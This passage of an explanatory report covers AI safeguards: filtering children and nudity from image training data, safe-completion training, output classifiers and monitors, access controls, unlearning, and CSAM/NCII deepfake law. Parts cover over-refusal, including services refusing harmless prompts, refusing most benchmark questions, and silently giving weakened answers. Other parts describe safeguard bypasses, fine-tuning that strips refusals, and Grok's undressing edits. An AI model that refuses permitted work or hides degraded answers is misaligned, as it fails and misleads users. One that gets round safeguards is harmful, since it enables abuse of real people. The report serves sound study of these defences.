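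They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in pictures, using 10,000 captioned web pictures of people. The best one combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a search of the captions for 556 words and phrases for children. It found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child. It also wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not, partly because the search matched letters inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". Only about a third of the flagged pictures showed a child.

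Creţu and colleagues ran this filter on two large collections. In CC3M, with 2.3 million pictures of all kinds, it removed 27.2% of the pictures and left an estimated 9,800 that showed children. In LAION-Face, with 34.3 million pictures of people, it removed 26.7% and left about 519,000 that showed children. The detection rate was lower in LAION-Face, at 87.3%, but the filter missed more pictures there mainly because the collection is much larger.

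### Counting the tries

For each collection, the researchers trained two image models with the design of the early Stable Diffusion models, one on all the pictures and one on the filtered ones. They generated pictures from prompts for a child wearing glasses and recruited 1,135 people to judge them. A picture counted as a success if the person rating it was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses.

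Creţu and colleagues measured how many tries it takes to get such a picture. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $r$. All of $n$ independent tries fail with probability $(1-r)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-r)^n$. The measure is the smallest number of tries that brings this chance up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$Q_\alpha = \min\{\, n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha \,\}$$

For example, if a user asks a model for a cat in a top hat and a quarter of the pictures show one, then $r = 0.25$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the measure is 11, because the chance of getting at least one such picture is $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.944$ after ten tries and $1 - 0.75^{11} \approx 0.958$ after eleven.

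The filtered model needed 12 tries to produce a picture of a child wearing glasses when trained on CC3M, and 9 when trained on LAION-Face. A result of 12 implies that between 22% and 24% of single tries succeeded. When the researchers searched automatically for better prompts, the numbers fell to 9 and 7. Filtering made the pictures harder to get, but only by a few tries compared with the unfiltered models. The measure is more useful for exposing a weak safeguard than for approving a strong one, because a determined person may be willing to let a computer run for days.

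The filter had a clearer effect on age. In pictures that counted as successes, the average apparent age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 years for CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. Older teenagers are hard to tell from adults, so they probably made up many of the pictures that the detector missed. The filter therefore helped by making young children much harder to generate, but the models could still generate teenagers of about fifteen, who are also children.

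All of this applies to people who can only send prompts. Anyone who can train the model further can undo most or all of the protection. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give closed models limited protection and open models none.

### Playgrounds and mothers

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes the other things those pictures show. The researchers gave each model the one-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman", 50 times each, and had people rate the results.

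Filtering LAION-Face made playgrounds much harder to generate. Raters' confidence that a picture showed one fell by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Filtering CC3M made no significant difference. LAION-Face contains only pictures with a human face, and most people in playgrounds are children, so the filter probably removed most of its playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's pictures show no people, which left plenty of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

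The filtered models could still generate mothers, but the mothers looked 12.5 years older with CC3M and 8.8 years older with LAION-Face. With LAION-Face, pictures of mothers and of women in general were also more likely to look like paintings than photographs. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they did not measure this. Mothers photographed without their children are presumably older on average than those photographed with them, so a filter can change how a model depicts mothers even if it doesn't target pictures of mothers.

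A general measure of picture quality barely reflected any of these changes. A more precise detector, with fewer false alarms, did not solve the problem either. LAION-Face mothers no longer looked significantly older, but the CC3M model now produced fewer playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues expect larger training sets to make missing concepts less of a problem, since more images of playgrounds would remain after filtering. They do not expect larger sets to fix the change in how mothers look, because the filter would still remove some kinds of mother more often than others.

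### Removing a whole ingredient

A developer who cannot reliably find images of children can instead remove all images of people from the training data. In 2021, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI did this for a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. According to Creţu and colleagues, GLIDE's developers could not get that version to produce any picture of a person, harmful or harmless. People are probably easier to filter out than children, since the filter does not have to judge age. But a model that cannot draw a nurse, a crowd or a family dinner is far less useful than any image model now on sale.

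The GLIDE results suggest that removing one ingredient thoroughly can stop people from getting the combination by prompting. A smaller experiment by Creţu and colleagues supports this. They wanted a model that completely lacked a concept, so they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Neither the name nor any of 20 written descriptions, each tried five times, produced the character.

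CommonCanvas produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse, which left open whether a model can assemble a character it has never seen. The model here could not, though one character and about a hundred pictures are limited evidence. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, it could draw the character, even with glasses.

A developer can remove a combination of concepts, whatever the prompt, by removing one of the concepts completely. But the concepts in the most harmful combinations are often common and useful. Children, unlike a fictional cat, appear in many pictures of other things, such as schools, holidays, hospitals and streets. A filter has to find nearly all of these pictures, and discarding them also removes some of the model's examples of those other things.

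### How far the stand-in can be trusted

Using glasses as a stand-in for sexual abuse material could make filtering look weaker than it is. Glasses are small, common and easy to add to a face, and the pictures in the experiment mostly showed faces, with any visible bodies clothed. Sexual abuse material is more complex, so a model might be much worse at assembling it from the few images of children that a filter misses. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this but cannot check it, because generating the material would be a crime.

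Their models were also small by commercial standards and were trained on millions of pictures, while large developers use billions. The researchers argue that this makes filtering look more effective than it is, because the same detector would miss far more pictures of children in a larger collection, and a better model would learn more from them. Their results offer some support for this, since the LAION-Face model needed fewer tries than the CC3M one. But LAION-Face consists entirely of pictures with faces, so its content may explain the difference just as well as its size.

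A large company could also do more than these researchers did, by paying people to check the pictures that automatic detectors classify with low confidence, or by filtering out adult sexual content as well as pictures of children, so that little of either remained. The researchers left glasses in the training data throughout, so their experiment did not measure how much harder it becomes to generate the combination when both parts are scarce.

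## What do refusals, filters and access rules achieve?

A developer who keeps two concepts that are harmful in combination in a model has to control how people use them. Besides refusal training and filters outside the model, the developer can monitor accounts for misuse and limit who gets one.

### Answering in part

Early refusal training taught a language model to either answer in full or decline, mostly based on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this is unreliable. OpenAI's o3 model gave a detailed answer to a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

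OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of three responses: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score is

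$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ measures helpfulness on the same scale. Suppose a dangerously detailed answer has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$. It earns nothing. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, and a safe general explanation with $h = 0.6$ earns 0.6, so training favours the explanation.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The model was previously supposed to refuse anything that resembled a request for criminal advice, but the decision now depends on whether an answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model gives a broad overview when asked about car thieves' methods. If the user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

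Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained with safe completion and an otherwise identical model given refusal training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers, who saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

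On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was trained with safe completion, but it differed from o3 in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of that gap.

The gain in helpfulness partly reflects the automated scoring scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and a refusal with safety advice 2. The largest gain, more than a point, came on malicious requests, where the user may have received nothing they asked for. A polite explanation is still useful to someone the model has misjudged. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It aims to keep which requests the model refuses unchanged, while steering the model to explain its refusals and offer alternatives.

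### Filters on a text model

Reviewers still judged about one in ten safe-completion answers unsafe, so training alone is a weak safeguard for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes rules about what to allow, such as college chemistry homework, and trains the filters on examples generated from those rules. Without filters, 86% of attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded. The first version of the filters cut this to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

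The second version saves computation by checking most conversations only lightly. A probe of the model's activations screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger filter that sees the request and the answer together. Because the probe refuses nothing itself, its false alarms use some extra computation but do not affect the user. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this system needs 40 times less computation than the researchers' baseline filter for whole exchanges.

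The new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. During a month of use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat the system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability.

These rates apply to a narrow subject. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model answers instead and the service displays a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% because a session can contain many requests, but the broader filters affected far more people.

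### Filters on an image service

OpenAI checks each request to its image service before the image model receives it. A second program, the monitor, then examines the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports OpenAI's tests of the service with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives some of the results for the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst on the larger set of categories.

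| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

A low figure in the last column can mean that the filters work well or that the model rarely produced anything forbidden. If every blocked attempt would otherwise have ended in a forbidden picture, the filters stopped 99% of sexual pictures but only 78% of those showing or assisting wrongdoing. Nudity is probably easier to recognise than a picture that could help someone commit a crime. The previous version of the service let through 1.64% overall, but the improvement since then could be due to chance.

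OpenAI does not publish the service's running cost or how often it refuses harmless requests. It has measured such refusals before, alongside forbidden outputs, when testing its earlier 4o image generator (OpenAI, 2025). Without the current service's rate of unnecessary refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the 1.09% comes from accurate filters or merely strict ones.

### Harmless requests that get refused

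*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake in image services. A language model wrote prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, and then turned each into a harmful counterpart. The table gives average refusal rates over nine categories, including privacy, copyright, violence and sexual content.

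| Service or model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer service | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an outside checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. The models tested are also older, so comparing them is more useful than looking at the rates alone. Stricter services generally refused more harmful and more harmless prompts, but the two versions of DALL-E 3 show that the trade-off is not fixed. The ChatGPT version refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the other version, but also 33 points more of the harmless ones.

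FLUX1.1 Pro refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often (72.5%) than harmful ones (58.4%). In one pair, a prompt for a video game about heroin smuggling was refused, while a prompt for a realistic smugglers' meeting was accepted. Rewriting harmless prompts in milder language lowered ChatGPT's refusal rate in this category from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

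Broad filters caused similar trouble for text. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they interfered when outside companies tried to measure Fable 5's abilities. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported that the service refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35%, sometimes switching to the weaker model halfway through. These tests do not sample everyday requests, but they include the professional work for which people buy such a model.

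Users cannot easily adapt to a rule they can't see. On Agents' Last Exam, the service recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on help with developing advanced language models, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of its traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic soon promised to show users when the limits applied. A hidden limit is worse for an honest user than a visible refusal, because the user may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work.

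### Weighing context and correcting mistakes

Keeping the ability in the model lets a developer apply different rules to different people. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for approved users. A security team defending a power grid can therefore get help that unapproved users can't. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge, it would have needed a second model for the security team.

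The rules can also rely on distinctions that are rarely marked in training data. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5 look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks it from doing so in compiled programs, where attackers more often look for them. Filtering the training data would hardly separate the two, because both require much the same knowledge of programming.

Developers can correct a filter without retraining the model behind it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after a technique for bypassing its safeguards prompted US export controls. The model returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Loosening a rule safely can take longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology filter's rules with outside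 experts, then retrained and tested the filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Doctors could get more help with clinical tasks, but the service still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

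Despite the improvement, Anthropic still had to decide what the filters should block. It chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was more capable. Even so, Fable 5.1's filters made fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. OpenAI uses automated checks and human reviewers to look for signs of biological misuse on its image service, and suspends some accounts. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find attacks spread across several conversations. It says it logs staff access to this data and does not use it for training. Even so, every customer gives up some privacy so that the company can find a few abusers.

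### Published weights

On a closed service, a determined enough user may get past any of these safeguards. With open weights, most of them work only if the user cooperates, because whoever runs the model also decides whether to run the filters. When Cheng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model itself refused nothing, and the few refusals in their results came from a checker they had chosen to enable. Developers also can't monitor accounts, because a person who runs the model at home has no account.

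Undoing refusal training takes much less fine-tuning than teaching a subject from scratch, because the fine-tuning only has to change how the model responds to a request. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, even fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened refusals. Safe completion has the same limitation, because the model retains the dangerous details that the reward trains it to leave out.

### Checking who is asking

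Judging the text of a request more accurately does not always settle whether to answer it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous could send exactly the same words, and either could invent a reassuring explanation. Wybitul proposes that the service check something harder to fake, such as an identity document or a professional certificate.

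Experts would first sort sensitive knowledge by subject and risk. In a biology example, basic facts are open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and knowledge of viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, a classifier would identify its category and the service would check whether the user has the required credentials. If the user doesn't, the service can refuse and say which check to complete. In doubtful cases, it might answer but keep a more detailed log.

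Wybitul argues that asking for credentials improves on ordinary refusals if the service asks only where it would otherwise have refused, because some people gain answers and nobody loses any. This is convincing for users, but it holds for safety only if dangerous people rarely obtain credentials, and they might borrow, steal or buy an approved account. Asking for credentials where the service now answers freely could prevent more harm, but it would also make access harder for people who currently don't need them.

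The companies would rely on existing institutions to vet users. For the middle tier, Wybitul suggests commercial identity services or ORCID, a register of researchers, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. An identity check discourages misuse and leaves a record for investigators, but it doesn't show what a person intends to do. An ORCID record alone shows even less, because anyone can register. The higher tier depends on government certificates, and the $2 does not include the time and money needed to earn one.

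To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul imagines a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. Based on data about how people use Anthropic's models, it would affect only 0.85% of queries. Most users would never notice the system, but a virologist might have to deal with it all day. Researchers in countries without equivalent certificates could not pass verification. Wybitul suggests that companies work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve these researchers by hand. The system would also link sensitive questions to real names, creating a risk of surveillance and leaks.

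In practice, the developer largely decides who gets access. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers, and plans to widen access in consultation with the US government. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Selecting partners one at a time probably keeps out more impostors than a $2 identity check, but it favours large, well-connected organisations over independent researchers. Access rules can also restrict features instead of subjects. OpenAI opened its Sora 2 video service by invitation and limited uploads showing realistic people.

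Wybitul also suggested storing each restricted subject in its own part of the model, so that the service could detect when an answer used that part. This was only a theory in 2025. Roland and colleagues have since built removable modules, which make the storage part of the proposal more plausible, at least in small models.

### Knowledge in a locked library

The restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggested for filtered models goes further, because it keeps the knowledge out of the model. When a vetted user asks a question, the service finds the relevant passages in the database and adds them to the prompt. The developer could publish the model, since the database would stay on the developer's servers.

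The filtered models' success with supplied abstracts gives some reason to think this would work. However, finding an answer in a short abstract is much easier than planning a research project, which may require connecting ideas from many papers or noticing that a relevant one exists. A filtered model with access to a good library could therefore still be of little help to a virologist.

The library needs the same vetting as any other access scheme, so it would shut out the same people. Somebody also has to collect, update and guard the documents. Expert collections like WMDP are expensive to make, though a developer might save money by reusing the documents its filter had set aside. A leak would be serious if the model's weights were public, because anyone with both could give the model the missing text. Even then, the damage would be limited to what was in the library and what the model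 could do with it.

### Refusing what the model has forgotten

A model that has lost a subject may respond to questions about it with nonsense or invented facts. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to combine unlearning with a reliable refusal. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score, $z_v$. They combine these scores into a single number, the free energy:

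$$E = -T \log \sum_v e^{z_v/T}$$

The developer chooses $T$. If $T = 1$ and the vocabulary had only three tokens, scores of 8, 1 and 1, which strongly favor one token, would give an energy of about −8.0. Scores of 1, 1 and 1, which favor none, would give about −2.1. Yang and colleagues train the model to have high energy on the forgotten subject and low energy on everything else. When someone uses the model, a program calculates the energy and triggers a refusal if it is above a threshold. The model therefore does not have to understand a forbidden question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford used unfamiliar vocabulary to approach the same problem of refusing questions that a model does not understand.

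Energy is only an indirect sign of knowledge. Scores of 8, 8 and 8 give −9.1, lower than in the first example, even though the model has no preference. The measure works only if training keeps the general level of the scores comparable across questions. Yang and colleagues report that it improves on earlier methods by an average of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models across three unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP.

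For a closed service, this would give users a clear refusal instead of confident nonsense, and leave less knowledge for anyone who gets past the refusal. A person who downloads the model can skip the energy check, so the unlearning alone has to withstand fine-tuning.

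## Which sexual imagery should a model be unable to make?

Users can switch off the filters around a downloaded model, so a developer who publishes weights has good reason to consider removing the model's ability to make abusive sexual pictures. CSAM has no legitimate use for the public, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. But most other nude or sexual pictures of adults are lawful, and artists, doctors, teachers and adult performers have uses for them.

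### What a filter can recognise

The case for removal is strongest for CSAM, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make it. Investigators and authorised testers may need to, but they can use separate tools. The problem is also growing quickly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites US figures showing that reports of child exploitation involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though those reports also cover things like grooming guides. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

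Removing this ability is harder than justifying the decision to remove it. The experiment with children wearing glasses suggests that filtering images of children out of the training data gives only limited protection if the model has also learned from adult sexual images. A general image model could more easily do without adult sexual images than without images of children, so deciding whether to train on adult sexual images is partly a decision about child safety.

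It is hard to write a labelling rule for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because a picture doesn't show whether its subject consented. A nude image of a woman might be her own work, or a classmate might have made it to humiliate her. The developer has to either remove something broader, such as explicit images or recognisable people, or keep the model's ability to make such images and check for consent each time. Removing known faces would not protect private people, because a user can add a face from a few photographs.

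The victims are mostly women. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women (about one in six of the female members) and four men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. That category is broad, and only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that showed their biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudification" app, which visitors could use to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude.

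Adult nudity is much easier for a filter to recognise because it is visible in the picture. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, has released some versions of the model with adult nudity and others without most of it.

### Stable Diffusion with and without explicit images

Stability AI published the weights of the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It had trained the model on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web pictures that included a lot of pornography and some CSAM. The release came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could turn the filter off. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the company had tested how easily people could use the model to make NCII. Versions of the model became the main tools for making NCII.

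For version 2.0, released that November, the company used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. The retrained model could still produce some nudity, but people who wanted sexual pictures largely gave up on it. One Reddit user said the community had abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content" ("not safe for work", which mostly means sexual). Stability AI released the model's successor, SDXL, in July 2023. The company did not say in its technical report whether the training data included sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues think it had gone back to using them.

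They counted the variants of each version on Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned models. The last column follows from the other two.

| Version | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant | Non-sexual variants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

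Searches for sexual images on the site showed a similar pattern, returning at least 179,345 results for version 1, at least 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for version 2.

Kamachee and colleagues call this an empirical success for data filtering, but say that other changes to the model or users' preferences may have contributed. The last column suggests that these other factors mattered a great deal. Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual ones, so people were avoiding it for nearly everything. Relative to the model's general popularity, sexual use fell by a factor of about 2.4. Version 2 also used a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, and users complained that it was worse at celebrities and artists' styles.

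If users left because of the filter, filtering caused the whole fall, but losing users makes other developers reluctant to filter. The fall also did little to reduce the total amount of abuse, since version 1 was still available and SDXL soon replaced both versions.

When Stability AI announced version 2.1 in December 2022, it acknowledged that the filter had also greatly reduced the number of people in the training data, which made people harder to generate. The company loosened the filter so that it would discard fewer harmless pictures.

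In a third episode, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in June 2024, became notorious for drawing people on grass with missing or tangled limbs. Many users blamed the removal of nudes from its training data, and the episode is often cited as proof that filtering nudity ruins anatomy. In October, Stability AI conceded that the model had not fully met its own standards or its users' expectations, but it did not blame filtering when it announced the next version. The users' explanation is plausible, because nudes show how bodies fit together, but nobody outside the company has trained the same model with and without them to check.

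Black Forest Labs filtered nudity out of FLUX.2's pretraining data as the first of several safeguards, and it still markets FLUX.2 as a general image model. Filtering evidently need not make a model useless for drawing people. Kamachee and colleagues name FLUX models, alongside Stable Diffusion, as the main image models behind the earlier growth in sexual deepfakes, so FLUX.2's safeguards will have to hold up against people who already know how to adapt the company's models.

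### Which video models people use

Kamachee and colleagues expect video to repeat the history of still images. They picked the ten families of open video models that each had more than 10,000 recent downloads in October 2025 on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, and searched for each family on six Reddit forums, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai models. The table gives each family's share of the sexual results, with its share of the non-sexual results in brackets.

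| Model family | Reddit searches | Variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% (15.8%) | 62.0% (41.2%) | 94.1% (90.6%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (24.0%) | 7.8% (8.8%) | not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (8.7%) | 15.9% (23.7%) | 4.9% (3.3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (10.9%) | 5.9% (2.5%) | 1.0% (6.1%) |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% (4.4%) | 0.7% (13.6%) | not available |

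Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, dominates. Kamachee and colleagues describe the first four families as disproportionately sexual in their use, but only Wan has a larger share of the sexual results than of the non-sexual ones in every column. Its share of Civitai's sexual videos is still close to its share of the non-sexual ones, so its general popularity explains most of its lead. The counts cover sexual content in general, which the researchers used as a stand-in for NCII because they could not search for NCII itself without legal and ethical problems.

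They argue that this pattern follows from developers' choices, and that developers who train a realistic video model on sexual material, add few safeguards and publish the weights are foreseeably contributing to harm they could have reduced. The researchers read the ten developers' technical reports and wrote to all of them. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, briefly. None of the ten reported any training after pretraining to suppress sexual content, or any tests of whether fine-tuning could bring out the ability to generate it. Five had licences that mentioned NCII, including Stable Video Diffusion's, which has two sections on it.

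However, whether a developer reports safeguards does not predict misuse very well. Genmo, the developer of Mochi 1, reported none of the measures on the researchers' list, yet people hardly used its model for sexual content. Alibaba reported, in one sentence, that it filtered its training data by scoring all of it for sexual content, yet its model ranked first for such use. Perhaps the filter was weak, or so many people fine-tuned the model on sexual videos that the filter made little difference. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that developers disclose too little for anyone to link particular safeguards to later harm.

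### Does making abuse harder reduce it?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on a new model are worthwhile even after a capable model without them becomes available, because obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. Their main evidence comes from online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The analogy is limited because a person who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, whereas there is no legal version of a fake nude of a classmate. They also point out that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. Those are the people most likely to give up, but nobody has measured how many do.

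One attempt to make misuse harder had mixed results. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new rules, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

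Sharing fine-tuned models also weakens the protection that data filtering and unlearning provide. If a model was trained on filtered data, one person can collect the missing images and fine-tune it, and everyone else can download the result. Kamachee and colleagues mention an unlearning method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, but that is a modest effort if thousands of people can use the resulting model. Filtering therefore works best when the sites that host models also remove variants built for abuse.

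### Closed services

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, had most of the safeguards that Stable Diffusion lacked. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked finished pictures and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got it to generate some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case in which people used it to produce NCII on a large scale.

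Elon Musk's company xAI keeps Grok's weights closed but deliberately allowed its video service to produce sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues included Grok in their Reddit searches in November 2025. Its share of the sexual results was 0.58 times its share of the non-sexual ones, so by their measure it looked less worrying than the most misused open models. In late December, users of the social network X began using Grok's image-editing feature to undress people in photographs, and Grok generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. NBC News reported that X limited some of these images after a public backlash but that Grok would still make them.

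The episode shows that past use of a service can be a poor guide to how people will use a new feature. Image editing starts from a photograph of a particular person, so users no longer had to train the model on that person's face. xAI had not released the model's weights, so it could have blocked these edits for everyone at once.

OpenAI still takes the restrictive approach to images, and its ChatGPT Images 2.5 service blocked most of the company's test prompts for forbidden sexual pictures. Those tests do not show how the service handles requests from a life-drawing teacher or a nurse.

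### What the law requires

None of the main new laws requires a general image model to be unable to make CSAM or NCII. They prohibit tools built to make such material, require safeguards, or cover only what people publish.

| Law | What it targets | Does it cover a general image model? | What it requires of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems that produce CSAM or realistic NCII | Yes, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible | Reasonable and adequate safeguards |
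| UK Crime and Policing Act, section 72 | Tools made or adapted to create CSAM | Probably not, unless someone adapts it | Not to make, hold or supply such a tool |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publication of NCII | No | Nothing |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Tools that someone has used for unlawful deepfakes | Yes | Reasonable safeguards |

The EU rule is the most detailed. The European Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act did not include it. The governments of the member states and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has applied since 2 December.

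A company may not offer a system in the EU that is intended to produce CSAM, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Other systems are banned if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general image model can easily meet the first condition, so its legality depends on its safeguards. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the same interpretation of the ban and lists filtering of training data first among the measures that developers should take.

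According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output. A developer can therefore comply through removal, suppression or both.

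For open-weight models, the phrase about technical modification may matter most. Switching off a separate filter takes one line of code, which is hard to call a significant modification, while collecting thousands of images and fine-tuning a model on them looks much more like one. If regulators agree, an open model with unfiltered training data and a removable filter would probably break the rule, while one trained on well-filtered data might not. The law would then favour removing the concept from open models without formally requiring it. A developer who publishes only weights might also argue that a bare model is not yet an "AI system". The preamble mentions open-source releases, but only as something to consider when deciding how a company should respond to misuse. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the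 misuse of open-weight models.

The ban on NCII does not cover most adult nudity. It excludes pictures that show nobody identifiable, cartoons, medical simulations, and anything the person shown has explicitly agreed to. It also excludes realistic pictures that expose no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the images Grok users made put women in bikinis or underwear, so this ban would not have covered them, though privacy law or other rules might.

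Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began.

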